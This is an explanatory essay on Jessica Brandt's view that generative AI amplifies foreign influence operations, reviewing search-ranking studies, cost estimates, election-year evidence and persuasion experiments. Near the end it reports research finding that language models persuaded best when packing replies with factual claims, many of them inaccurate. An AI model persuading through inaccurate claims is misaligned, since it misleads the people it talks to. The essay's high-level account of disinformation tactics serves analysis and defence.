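# Jessica Brandt on generative AI as an amplifier of disinformation

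## Brandt's work on foreign influence before generative AI

Jessica Brandt is a US policy researcher and former intelligence official who studies how foreign governments try to sway opinion in other countries. In 2023 she argued that generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request) would probably worsen foreign disinformation campaigns, mostly by making familiar methods cheaper and more effective. By then she had spent about four years writing on Russian and Chinese propaganda, and much of her reasoning about AI comes directly from that work.

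From 2019 to 2021 Brandt was head of policy and research at the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund that tracks what Russian, Chinese and Iranian officials and state media publish online. Brookings, the Washington think tank, then made her policy director of its Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative. She left in 2023 to become the first director of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which pools the US intelligence agencies' analysis of subversive, undeclared, criminal or coercive foreign influence. She ran the center until 2025, including during the 2024 election. She is now a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a foreign-policy think tank. CFR's biography of her credits her with building a process for applying the agencies' media forensics to AI-enabled campaigns against US elections.

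### What an influence operation looks like

An influence operation is an organised effort, usually covert or deceptive, to shape the opinions or behaviour of a target audience. The standard example is Russia's campaign around the 2016 US presidential election. Staff at the Internet Research Agency, a "troll farm" in St Petersburg, ran social media accounts under the names of invented Americans to inflame arguments over race, immigration and the candidates. Separately, Russian military intelligence officers sent phishing emails, which trick people into giving away their passwords, to Hillary Clinton's campaign and the Democratic Party. They stole thousands of private messages and released them before the vote through WikiLeaks and other outlets. Stealing documents to publish them at a damaging moment is called hack and leak.

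The troll farm relied on manual labour. Williams (2023), in *Search engine manipulation to spread pro-Kremlin propaganda*, describes the work of Vitaly Bespalov, who joined as a writer in 2014. On an average day he received one article about Ukraine and instructions to rewrite it 20 times, keeping about 70% of the text in each version. Large language models, the kind of generative AI that produces text, are very well suited to this work.

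By late 2021, though, Brandt thought Russia's methods had changed. She wrote in TechCrunch's *Putin and Xi's evolving disinformation playbooks pose new threats* that the Kremlin no longer relied mainly on troll farms for bulk content and had turned to military intelligence for narrower operations that platforms would find harder to detect. She gave more examples in her prepared testimony for *The Global Information Wars*, a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing on May 3, 2023. Russian operatives had rented the accounts of real local users. People with links to the Internet Research Agency had secretly run an online publication and hired real freelance journalists to write for it.

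Russia was already producing disinformation in volume in 2016. Afterwards, it looked for ways to hide its involvement and sound local. This history is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which AI gives Russia the volume it had always lacked.

### Why doubt favours autocrats

All this work rests on Brandt's view, which she set out to the senators, that the United States was in a persistent, asymmetric contest with authoritarian governments over politics, economics, technology and information. She said information might prove the most consequential of these.

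Moscow and Beijing block many Western platforms at home, which shields them from critics, while their officials and state media post freely on the same platforms to reach everyone else. They face almost no consequences for lying, and they can get much of what they want without persuading anyone. Voters in a democracy have to believe that they can find out what is true, because otherwise they have no basis for judging a government or replacing it. An autocrat's hold on power doesn't depend on that belief, so widespread doubt about what is true hurts democracies much more than autocracies.

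After Russian-backed forces shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing all 298 people on board, Russian state media spread multiple false claims about the cause. In *Autocratic Approaches to Information Manipulation*, Brandt (2022) cites the case as one of several in which the Kremlin pushed conspiracy theories that at times contradicted each other. The theory explains these contradictions, which would be a mistake if the aim were to convince people of a particular story but help if the aim is to make them give up on finding out what happened.

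Brandt also described "perception hacking", a Russian technique that exploits the public's awareness of Russian interference. Once people expect meddling, claiming to have manipulated an election does damage even if the claim is false. She later reasoned similarly about deepfakes, which are synthetic audio, video or images of people doing or saying things they never did or said.

Brandt accepted that openness gives democracies large advantages in the long run, and her proposals for a US response build on them. David Stilwell, a retired Air Force general who testified beside her in May 2023, pointed to a disadvantage for autocracies that she had not discussed. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to restrict and filter its AI systems until they produced only the answers it wanted, which would make them poor aids to decision-making.

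A bigger difficulty is that Brandt's framework offers no way to measure how much doubt Moscow adds to the distrust Americans already feel. They have plenty of domestic reasons to distrust what they read. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview *AI's Impact on the 2024 U.S. Elections, With Jessica Brandt*, she called polarisation roughly the "number one obstacle" to overcoming foreign interference, because it supplies the material that foreign operations use.

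### What Russia and China each want

Brandt insisted on distinguishing Russia from China. Her testimony to a House subcommittee on June 21, *Countering China and Russia's asymmetric activity in Latin America* (Brandt, 2023), drew the contrast from an article she had written with Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute. She argued that Russia is by many measures a declining power that wants to disrupt its rivals' alliances and institutions now. It has little to lose from exposure and may even gain from it, since an accusation of meddling makes Russia look important. She described China as a rising power with a great deal to lose, which wants an admiring audience and a new international order on better terms for itself.

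Brandt illustrated the difference in that testimony by observing that Russian state media almost never cover Russia, while Chinese state media cover China a great deal.

Russia and China also differ in skill. In the podcast, Brandt described Russia as very good at understanding the societies it targets and finding their divisions. She thought China was "kind of bad" at this, especially far from home, and cited the backlash against its combative "wolf warrior" diplomats. Public attribution, which identifies who is behind an operation, should therefore worry Beijing but does much less to deter Moscow.

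The contrast is less reliable on the Chinese side. Brandt said that Beijing had considered interfering in the 2020 US election but decided against it because this was "just not their game". Her host, James Lindsay, answered that China had interfered in the politics of Canada and Australia. She agreed, and described a subtler system of offering inducements and winning over political leaders. Her earlier writing also suggests that China was already becoming less cautious. In May 2020, Brandt and Taussig argued that China was adopting Kremlin tactics during the coronavirus pandemic, and by the end of 2021 Brandt was calling Beijing considerably less risk-averse in its use of diplomats to push conspiracy theories. The contrast therefore describes a tendency at a particular time, and a forecast about AI that relies on Chinese restraint calls for some caution.

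### State media in search results

Brandt's most concrete evidence from this period comes from studies of search engines. She later argued that AI lets propagandists produce large amounts of content cheaply, and these studies are the best support in her own work for the idea that producing more content attracts more attention.

Brookings published *The surprising performance of Kremlin propaganda on Google News*, by Brandt and the data analyst Valerie Wirtschafter, on March 1, 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They searched Google News over seven days for "DPR" and "LPR", abbreviations for the breakaway Donetsk and Luhansk People's Republics. Russian state media supplied the top result for both terms on five of the seven days, and one of the top two on all seven. When Vladimir Putin recognised the two regions as independent, four of the top ten results for "Kiev",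 the Russian-derived spelling, came from Kremlin outlets.

Searches for the regions' full names, by contrast, led to what looked like curated pages of authoritative reporting. Whether a reader searched for an abbreviation or a full name could therefore determine whose account of the war appeared first.

Brandt and Wirtschafter searched only in English and in the United States, and they acknowledged that their searches were not the most common ones about the war. They also disclosed that Google and Microsoft give money to Brookings, though the findings were unflattering to Google. On the day of publication, Google announced that it was removing Russian state-funded publishers from Google News.

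The second study was much larger. In *Winning the Web*, Brandt, Schafer and colleagues (2022) followed 12 search terms every day for 120 days, from November 1, 2021 to February 28, 2022. Seven terms concerned Xinjiang, where China has interned Uyghurs on a mass scale, and five concerned the origins of COVID-19. The researchers recorded first-page results from Google Search, Google News, Bing Search, Bing News and YouTube, then checked each source against a list of Chinese state outlets and accounts.

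Of 70,042 results, 11,191 (16%) came from Chinese state media. The share was about 25% on Google News and YouTube and 18% on Bing News, but only 8% on Google Search and 5% on Bing Search. As expected, loaded phrases such as "Xinjiang debunked" often returned state media. More surprisingly, searches for "Xinjiang" alone returned at least one state outlet in the top ten news results on 106 of the 120 days, and in the top ten YouTube results on 118. News searches for "Uyghur" did so on only 10 days.

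Brandt and colleagues attribute much of this to resources. Search engines, and news searches especially, favour fresh material. A commercial newspaper covers Xinjiang when there is news and when it can afford to, and may then put the article behind a paywall. State outlets can publish free articles about it every day, whether or not anything has happened. Bret Schafer, one of the study's lead authors, said in The Wall Street Journal's *China Excels in Google Rankings on Xinjiang and Covid-19 Searches* that Chinese state media produce something about Xinjiang daily, while Western media and think tanks do not.

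Two of the COVID-19 terms show the mechanism. "Unit 731" was a Japanese biological weapons unit in occupied China during the Second World War that Chinese officials had made part of a conspiracy theory about the virus. A large body of reliable writing about the unit already existed, and state media never appeared on the first page of ordinary web searches for it, but they appeared in news searches every day because they had the newest articles there. The other term, "EVALI virologist", refers to a lung injury from vaping that Chinese state media had tried to connect to American laboratories and the pandemic. Hardly anyone else had written about the combination, leaving a gap in reliable material that researchers call a data void, and state media reached the first page of web results on 111 days.

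The advantage of publishing in volume was smaller on some topics. State media made up more than a fifth of results for the Xinjiang terms but under 8% for the COVID-19 terms. The researchers speculated that this was because reliable outlets had published a great deal about the pandemic, and because the platforms had worked harder to keep bad health information down. If either explanation is right, a steady stream of propaganda does best where it faces little competition from reliable outlets or little moderation by platforms.

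The researchers also did not measure what people clicked on or came to believe. One YouTube video insinuating that the virus came from Fort Detrick, a US Army research site in Maryland, held the top position for that search on 78 days. It had nearly 27,000 views, which is not many for a global propaganda effort on the world's largest video site.

Counting only official outlets understated Beijing's presence. The team found 19 nominally independent news sites that had reprinted Chinese state articles word for word. Counting those sites would add nearly 10% to the total, and including videos by influencers with ties to Beijing would raise the YouTube count by 27%.

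It remained unknown whether China or Russia had tried to manipulate search rankings, and in both studies the authors acknowledged that the high rankings might be a by-product of the volume the outlets published. For the later argument about AI, intent matters less than the fact that these were established outlets with names, staff and years of archives, because search engines weigh a source's authority as well as its freshness. The studies give good reason to think that an outlet that publishes constantly can win prominent placement on neglected subjects, but much less reason to think that anonymous machine-written pages could do the same.

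### When AI entered the argument

Generative AI appears late in Brandt's published work. The selected list of her publications at Brookings has more than 40 entries through June 2023, none with a title about generative AI and disinformation. The only entry with AI in its title is *Succeeding in the AI competition with China*, a September 2022 strategy paper with four co-authors.

In her prepared testimony of May 3, 2023, Brandt treated AI as an opportunity. She suggested that the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, might use it to translate its best journalism quickly and at low cost. AI as a threat came up only near the end of the hearing, when Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska asked how worried the witnesses were about deepfakes. He mentioned a fake video of Ukraine's president announcing a surrender and a pro-Chinese operation that had used AI-generated news anchors.

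Brandt replied that recent advances in video, text and audio "could have enormous effects" on the information environment. They might change who runs influence operations, how those people behave, and how persuasive and easy to discover the content is. She described the liar's dividend as a second-order consequence, in which a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake once people know that convincing fakes exist. She tied this to her older concern that democracies need citizens who trust what they see and hear.

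By May 2023, Brandt had outlined her argument in a few spoken sentences. Ricketts had also asked how the United States should respond, and Brandt suggested only paying attention. Seven weeks later, she did not mention generative AI in her House testimony on Latin America.

Brandt set out her argument more fully in an interview with Lindsay on The President's Inbox, CFR's foreign-policy podcast, released on September 12, 2023. She described four risks: deepfakes, mass-produced messages, personalised persuasion and a spreading disbelief in objective truth. She gave a written statement to the Senate's AI Insight Forum on November 8. In June she had told the House subcommittee that the new Foreign Malign Influence Center should work across the usual divisions within government and share what it could with companies and the public. She was running the center by the end of the year.

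## How Brandt says generative AI strengthens influence operations

Brandt organized her written evidence to the Senate's AI Insight Forum, *Statement of Jessica Brandt* (2023), around the four risks she had described in the podcast two months earlier. She noted that the risks overlapped and called any forecast in the field "inherently conjectural". The statement is only four pages long, and in several places she names a danger without explaining how it would come about, though she explains many of the missing steps in the podcast.

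Much of Brandt's reasoning about text follows *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), a report by Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues from OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The report draws on a workshop they held with 30 experts in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. It sorts the likely effects of language models into effects on who runs influence operations, how those people behave and what they publish. Brandt used the same three categories in her answer to Senator Ricketts in May 2023, and her November statement links to the report twice. Goldstein and colleagues were highly confident that propagandists would find language models useful, but much less sure how propagandists would use them.

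### Fake recordings and private conversations

By 2023 anyone could cheaply imitate a real person's voice or make a realistic picture of them. The use that attracted most attention was the "October surprise", a damaging story that breaks late in an American campaign, leaving the victim little time to respond. A foreign government could fabricate a recording of a candidate and release it days before the vote. Brandt noted that people might worry the fake had affected the result even if it hadn't.

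In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Brandt said she expected a fake video of a presidential candidate to be exposed very quickly. She was more concerned about less obvious targets. In her example, someone releases a supposedly leaked phone call in which an election official appears to admit wrongdoing, and many accounts then spread the story across several platforms. Hardly anyone knows what the official sounds like, so the clip is hard to judge by ear. Lindsay pointed out that mayoral and House races are similarly vulnerable because the national press doesn't watch them closely. Brandt also expected foreign governments to target prominent journalists, whom she regarded as democratic institutions in their own right.

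None of this strictly requires AI. In 2020, photographs of supposedly discarded ballots fed claims of fraud without being faked by software. In her statement, Brandt conceded that she could not see why anyone would choose AI for automated calls that give voters false polling instructions, when simpler material would probably work just as well.

Unlike a recording, an automated call that uses generative AI can hold a conversation. The software can ask a voter what worries her and reply with whatever is most likely to anger or mislead her. Brandt thought this would suit Russia's aim of deepening American divisions. She was also concerned that candidates can't answer false claims made about them in private phone calls, because they have no way of hearing the calls. The same problem arises in closed groups on WhatsApp and Signal.

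The idea was somewhat plausible in 2023. Goldstein and colleagues cited research in which talking to a chatbot influenced people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine, and they expected chatbots based on language models to be more powerful. It is more doubtful that the calls would stay secret. An operation that called 100,000 voters would almost certainly reach some who recorded the call or told a reporter, so candidates would probably find out about a large campaign even if they missed most of the conversations.

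### Invented constituents and invented crowds

Brandt worried that a foreign operator could use a language model to send a legislator thousands of letters from people who do not exist, each in different words. Letters about a bill are normally informative partly because each one takes somebody time to write. Faked letters might lead the legislator to misjudge what voters want. Staff might also stop trusting the mail, and real constituents would then lose a way of being heard. Brandt had the same concerns about government agencies that invite public comments on proposed rules. She thought the damage would extend to foreign policy, because the ability to find out what citizens want and adjust to it is one of a democracy's advantages over an autocracy.

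Americans had already seen a crude version of this in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plans for net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University write in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that an organised campaign against net neutrality generated more than 8 million comments, and one college student who supported net neutrality used a script to generate another 7 million. The manipulation was easy to spot because only 6% of the 21.7 million comments were unique, whereas a language model could have worded each one differently.

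Kreps and Kriner tested in 2020 whether such letters would pass as genuine. Their article in *New Media & Society* is the most direct experimental evidence behind Brandt's warning about inboxes. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers gave these letters as examples to GPT-3, then OpenAI's best language model, and had it write 100 more for each position on each issue. They sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators.

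*Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) reports that legislators answered 17.3% of the students' emails and 15.4% of GPT-3's, a small but statistically significant difference. The two reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health. On education, GPT-3's was slightly higher, though the gap could have been chance. On the other three issues, it was about four percentage points lower.

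Those figures are good evidence that a machine could replace a human writer of fake letters, but weaker evidence about the effect of a flood of such letters. Each legislator received only four or five emails, and a reply doesn't show that the legislator's view of public opinion changed. The students were not real constituents of these legislators either, so Kreps and Kriner compared two kinds of invented constituents.

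Some recipients noticed problems. One GPT-3 letter came from "Rebecca Johnson", who described herself as a single father. Several legislators said they looked for local details, and some represented districts so small that an unfamiliar name gave the sender away. Members of Congress would find such checks harder, but they can commission polls and hold town meetings, which Kreps and Kriner recommended as the value of written messages fell. Better models also make fewer mistakes like the one in the Rebecca Johnson letter, so looking for such errors was always likely to become less effective.

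Brandt thought Russia would spam inboxes, since that makes democracies harder to govern. She doubted that China would, though she added that she could be wrong. She expected China instead to create large numbers of convincing online personas, perhaps able to hold conversations, who all seem to agree with Beijing about Xinjiang or other sensitive subjects. A reader who sees hundreds of apparently ordinary people taking the same view may conclude that it is common. The personas also make critics harder to find.

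Both countries could use language models to write long articles for state media or for websites that hide their connection to a government. Goldstein and colleagues illustrate the advantage with two Russian operations that failed. In the first, Russian military intelligence ran a site called the Inside Syria Media Center under the names of invented journalists. It failed after these "journalists" began to plagiarise one another and an editor who had received a submission grew suspicious. In the second, people linked to the Internet Research Agency hired freelance journalists, who exposed the operation by looking into who they were working for. A language model can write original articles in seconds, so an operation using one would not need to plagiarise or to hire writers who might expose it.

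Goldstein and colleagues found in an experiment that GPT-3 could already write propaganda articles nearly as persuasive as those from real covert campaigns. Brandt also expected that a larger volume of machine-written material would help state media keep their high positions in search results. She acknowledged that independent outlets could use the same tools to catch up, but thought the state outlets were better organised and more motivated.

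Large volumes of unique text would also make operations harder to find. Investigators caught many early networks of automated accounts because the accounts posted identical text, known as "copypasta". Goldstein and colleagues say that some well-resourced governments had since moved to fewer, more carefully developed personas run by people. With language models, an operator could run as many accounts as the old networks did, with personas as varied as the human-run ones.

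Brandt's earlier work suggests a limit to this advantage, because better writing does not hide an account's registration data. In a 2020 paper for the Alliance for Securing Democracy, Brandt and Frankland explained that investigators had identified the Internet Research Agency's earlier trolls largely through such data, including phone numbers and internet addresses that did not match where the account holders said they lived.

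### What a language model saves a propagandist

Brandt said that AI would make messages "almost costless" to create, but she gave no figures. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, had tried to estimate the saving. Musser, who also worked on the report by Goldstein and colleagues, assumed that a person would still check each post before publishing it. The cost then depends on how fast people can check drafts and how many of the drafts they can use:

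cost per usable post = (labour cost of checking one draft + cost of generating it) ÷ share of drafts that are usable

Musser took wages and workloads from job advertisements and press reports about Russian troll farms. Pay ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour, and workers wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour. A post written by hand cost 44 cents on average.

If a worker can prompt the model and check a draft five times as fast as writing a post from scratch (Musser's range is two to ten times), the labour costs 8.8 cents a draft. Running the model adds about 1 cent. If three in four drafts are usable, each usable post costs 9.8 ÷ 0.75, or about 13 cents. Ten million posts would cost $4.4 million by hand and $1.3 million with the model, a saving of roughly $3.1 million. Musser ran the calculation 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs and got an average saving of $3 million, with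 95% of results between $430,000 and $9.4 million. On average, the model started to save money once a quarter of its drafts were usable.

These figures cover only the writing of short posts. Musser left out the cost of building and maintaining fake accounts and getting the posts in front of people, but acknowledged that this may be much larger than the cost of writing for some operations. The calculation also leaves out any improvement in quality, which could be worth more to a propagandist with poor English than the savings on wages. It also doesn't establish that propagandists will switch to generative AI. Some analysts predicted a wave of Russian deepfakes in 2018, but Musser notes that deepfakes remained a minor part of Russian operations for years after the technology existed.

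The saving looks modest at the scale of known operations. Musser used data that Twitter released on networks it had removed between October 2018 and December 2021 to estimate that Russia had posted about 5 million tweets and China 3.9 million. Those counts are probably far too low, but at 31 cents a post they imply savings of about $1.5 million for Russia and $1.2 million for China. Savings of that size would matter to a private company selling disinformation but very little to a major government.

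### Reading the audience

Brandt drew the same conclusion about China in the podcast. Lower costs would help, she said, but China is rich and would find the money for whatever it wanted to do. Its problem was that it often misread foreign audiences, and she thought AI might help with that.

One tool Brandt had in mind was sentiment analysis software, which estimates how people feel about a subject from what they write and could help Chinese officials see what Americans care about. The other was A/B testing, which means showing different versions of a message to different people and keeping the one that gets the stronger response. A propagandist who has to pay for every version will test only a few. With a language model, the operator can produce hundreds, see which ones people click on or share, and spread those. Brandt pointed out that the operator could also learn which platform works best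 for a message and which audience will pass it on. A Chinese official who doesn't understand American politics could, in principle, find an effective message by trial and error.

This is the most original part of her case, because she identifies a weakness that money had not fixed. Contemporary evidence supports her view of the weakness. *The United States Isn't Ready for the New Age of AI-Fueled Disinformation* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino, 2023) described a Chinese network that had bought advertisements to promote its posts. People still appeared to be running the network, and its real-world results were marginal.

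It is less certain that testing would solve the problem. Testing only works if enough real people see the messages, and a network with almost no followers produces little to learn from. Clicks are also a poor measure of persuasion. A post that enrages Americans about their own politics may get far more clicks than one that praises China, so a Chinese operator who chooses messages by clicks could end up with a campaign that serves Russia's aims better than China's.

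Brandt also assumed that more personal messages would be more persuasive, but in early 2023 Goldstein and colleagues considered this uncertain. They thought language models might write a different article for every combination of reader characteristics, which no human staff could do. Whether this was worth doing would depend on how much more persuasive the tailored articles were than one or a few good articles written by people.

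Personalisation has a simpler use in phishing, where the attacker needs to fool only one person with a password. A language model can write a fluent email that mentions the target's job and colleagues, and a cloned voice can follow up by phone. Brandt called the hack and leak, which began with phishing, arguably the most consequential element of Russia's 2016 operation. She singled out congressional campaigns as likely targets because many are small, new organisations with little to spend on security. In this kind of operation, AI helps the attacker steal documents that can be genuine, so detecting synthetic media would not stop their spread.

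### Doubt about what is true

In the podcast Brandt called "nihilism about the existence of objective truth" the most important of the four risks, and she expected deepfakes to have their biggest impact this way. People who know that software can fabricate a convincing recording have a reason to doubt even real ones, whether or not any particular fake succeeds. In her November statement she said people were already disregarding real images in the war between Israel and Hamas because AI-generated ones might be circulating. She added that companies were building language models into search engines even though the models sometimes invent authoritative-looking sources.

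Kreps (2023) had voiced a similar fear in May in *The Perils and Prospects of Generative AI in Democratic Representation*. She warned that because people could not tell AI-generated text from human writing, they might come to believe everything or, worse, nothing.

The same distrust produces the liar's dividend, a term coined by the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron. It complicates efforts to educate the public, because a warning about deepfakes also makes it easier to dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

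Brandt compared the effect to perception hacking, in which someone claims a manipulation that never happened. Brandt and Frankland give an example from the day of the 2018 US midterm elections, when a website claiming to belong to the Internet Research Agency announced that it had run a successful influence campaign undetected. The site published a list of fake Instagram accounts and a spreadsheet of supposed advance results for every Senate race, and people connected with it sent taunting messages to reporters.

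Boasting appeals to propagandists because it requires neither a large network nor a way past a platform's defences. In Axios' *Facebook warns of "perception hacks" undermining trust in democracy* (2020), Nathaniel Gleicher, Facebook's head of security policy, said that as it became harder for networks to stay hidden for long, their operators were exploiting the public's expectation of interference to seem more effective than they were. Generative AI strengthens that expectation. If voters already believe that machines can flood the internet with undetectable propaganda, a propagandist's claim to have done so sounds credible.

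Brandt had less evidence for this risk than for the others. Her example from the war came from a newspaper report and the idea of the liar's dividend came from a legal analysis, so she could describe the mechanism but had little evidence of how large the effect was. The 2018 website also failed to get the press attention its creators wanted, which suggests that perception hacking depends heavily on whether journalists repeat the claim.

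Government officials have a harder decision than journalists. Brandt and Frankland observed that officials who say too much about foreign interference may spread the belief that someone has compromised the election. If they say too little, partial or politically motivated leaks can damage trust. The Obama administration struggled with this choice in 2016, when the interference was real.

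## How serious the change is

Brandt's judgement of the danger was moderate by the standards of 2023. In her November statement, which Brookings published as *Propaganda, foreign interference, and generative AI* (2023), she said the technology was more likely to "exacerbate existing threats than to create wholly new ones". In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast she pointed out how much people had already done without it, such as slowing down a video of Nancy Pelosi to make her look drunk and speeding up a clip of the television reporter Jim Acosta. Yet in the same answer she called deepfakes a challenge at "a different order of magnitude".

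The two statements are compatible, since a familiar problem can become ten times bigger. They are harder to reconcile with her remark that simple fakes often work just as well. If a slowed-down video already fools people, a better fake adds little, so the increase has to come from something else. It could be the quantity of fakes, or the general doubt she expected deepfakes to cause even when nobody uses one. She didn't say which, and she gave no measure of either.

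Other people who worked on elections held much the same view. Five days before her statement, the American non-profit Protect Democracy called AI "an amplifier of threats rather than a new root cause" in *How generative AI could make existing election threats even worse* (2023). By October 2024 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, saw a consensus forming around that position.

### Alarm and scepticism in 2023

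Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, expected a far larger change. In *Generative AI could be an authoritarian breakthrough in brainwashing*, published in The Hill in February 2023, they predicted "a revolution in the speed, scale and credibility of autocratic influence operations." But they feared most for people living under the Chinese and Russian governments, and observed that open societies receive only a small fraction of the propaganda that Beijing and Moscow aim at their own populations. Brandt's four risks all concern democracies, so she directly disagrees with Drexel and Withers only about foreign operations, which they covered in about a paragraph.

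Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, called generative AI "uniquely suited to Internet-era propaganda". In *Political Disinformation and AI* (2023), he wrote that Russia interfered in the 2016 US election and that China, and then Iran, later joined in. He was especially concerned that lower costs would bring in more countries, as well as Americans themselves. He also described "persona bots", accounts that post about an invented everyday life and only occasionally about politics. One such bot has negligible influence, but he thought thousands or millions could have a lot more.

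Schneier had some doubt about how serious the change is. He wrote that "the hard part is distribution", because a propagandist needs accounts that stay active and people who pass the message on. He also listed several recent elections, including those in Turkey, Spain and Greece, that had no significant disinformation problems.

The sceptical case centres on distribution. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that misinformation was already plentiful and easy to produce, yet the average internet user consumed very little of it. Most of its audience was a small group of very active people, often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, who could already find all they wanted. More supply would not increase demand or the amount of attention people had. Better quality would also make little difference, because most people rarely see the material.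 The paper estimated that AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance towards misinformation.

This is a strong argument against the idea of a general flood of falsehood, but it covers only part of what worried Brandt. In her 2022 search study, Chinese state media published constantly and so reached people who searched for "Xinjiang" but weren't looking for misinformation. Simon and colleagues also set aside, as entirely speculative, the possibility that chatbots could form relationships with large numbers of people and then feed them falsehoods. They relied mostly on evidence from rich democracies with competitive media, so their argument barely addresses the fears of Drexel and Withers, because a government that controls the television news has little trouble with distribution.

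### More output, small audiences

Early evidence from the 2024 election year favoured the sceptics. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* reports that X users proposed more than 300,000 corrections to misleading posts over a year, and that just over 1% of these mentioned AI. AI was also mentioned in 6% of about 1,300 claims that PolitiFact had rated false since ChatGPT came out. Both figures are probably too low, since not every claim is checked and good fakes are hard to spot.

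A single fake can still matter at the right moment. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, an audio clip spread in which the leader of a pro-NATO party seemed to discuss buying votes. Fact-checkers quickly doubted it, but Slovakia's 48-hour ban on campaign news before a vote slowed the correction. The episode resembles the October surprise Brandt had described. No one knows whether the clip changed any votes.

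The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, said in its *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) that generative AI was helping to "improve and accelerate" parts of foreign influence operations, but that the agencies had not seen it revolutionise them. Brandt was directing the center that produced the update at the time, so it is largely her own view again, supported by the agencies' information, and isn't independent confirmation.

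The details in the update are more useful. Russia had made the most AI content about the election, in text, images, audio and video, though some of it had spread much further than the rest. Iranian operators had used AI to write articles in English and Spanish for fake news sites. But in line with Brandt's point about simple fakes, Russian operators had also staged a video, apparently with an ordinary camera and a willing performer, in which a woman claimed that Vice President Kamala Harris had hit her with a car and driven off.

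Sadek and Fulde-Hardy of Graphika, a company that investigates influence operations, reviewed nine campaigns a year later. In *Cheap Tricks* (2025) they concluded that AI had let the campaigns produce more content faster, but the quality stayed low and few real people engaged with it. CopyCop, a Russian operation, set up more than 200 websites in 2025, and its operators sometimes left their instructions to the AI in the published articles. A pro-Chinese network called Shadow Play had 120 million views on YouTube, but some of its videos had no comments, and fake accounts probably wrote many of the comments on others.

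Researchers can only review campaigns that somebody has caught, and careless ones are easier to catch, so this sample probably makes AI propaganda look clumsier than it is. Likes and comments are also only a rough measure of readership. VIGINUM, the French government's agency against foreign digital interference, judged that CopyCop had achieved very high visibility despite minimal engagement with its posts.

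The best before-and-after comparison is *Generative propaganda* (Wack and colleagues, 2025), which studied DCWeekly, a propaganda site with ties to Russia. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, the researchers examined nearly 23,000 articles and found that output doubled after the site's operators began using AI. The site also covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

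So AI gave DCWeekly more propaganda of the same quality, much as the cost calculations for language models would suggest. This doesn't show that the site gained influence. If it publishes twice as many articles for the same readers, they may just skip more of them. Even an operator who can buy an audience may not persuade it. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, cite an American campaign that showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect.

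Some newer operations use AI to support a front organisation. In August 2026, OpenAI described one in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*. People in Russia had used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel whose "sovereignty index" praised Russia and denigrated the West. The institute's website claimed that Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky were among its experts. ChatGPT had written none of the site's articles. OpenAI checked 36 of them and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere on the internet, including one about migration that carried the name of an Australian food scientist.

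Most of the posts got few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the campaign at the low end of the third level on the six-level Breakout Scale, which ranks operations by how far they spread. The company has an interest in reporting that misuse of its product achieved little.

The institute listed three current or former CFR experts, none of whom had heard of it. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (2026), Brandt agreed that the reach was modest but thought the infrastructure notable. AI had helped the operators promote it in several languages without the mistakes that used to give such campaigns away. The mistakes remained where the operators seem to have used ordinary machine translation. One article called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word.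 Brandt concluded that AI was "accelerating, if not wholly revolutionizing" these operations, which is almost exactly what the intelligence agencies had said two years earlier.

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI disclosed two more cases in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that Russian operators had run a fake Social Research Center in Latin America. They hired local people who apparently did not know whom they worked for, and much of the published research seems to have been the employees' own. Goldstein and colleagues had expected language models to spare propagandists the risk of hiring outsiders. These operators hired outsiders even though they had a language model, presumably because genuine researchers are more convincing. They used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and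 some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and used their names on nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). An outlet that accepts such an article already has readers, which solves part of the operators' distribution problem.

### Tailored messages and long conversations

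Brandt assumed that personalised messages would be more persuasive, but the largest experiments on the question give little support to that assumption. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. Giving a model information about the participant, such as their initial opinion, age or party, added only 0.43 points to the persuasive effect on average, and no method of personalising added more than one point.

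Conversation made a much bigger difference. People who talked with GPT-4o moved 2.9 points further than people who read a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the gap was 3.6 points. Models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, some of which were inaccurate. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most effective methods would move people by 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate.

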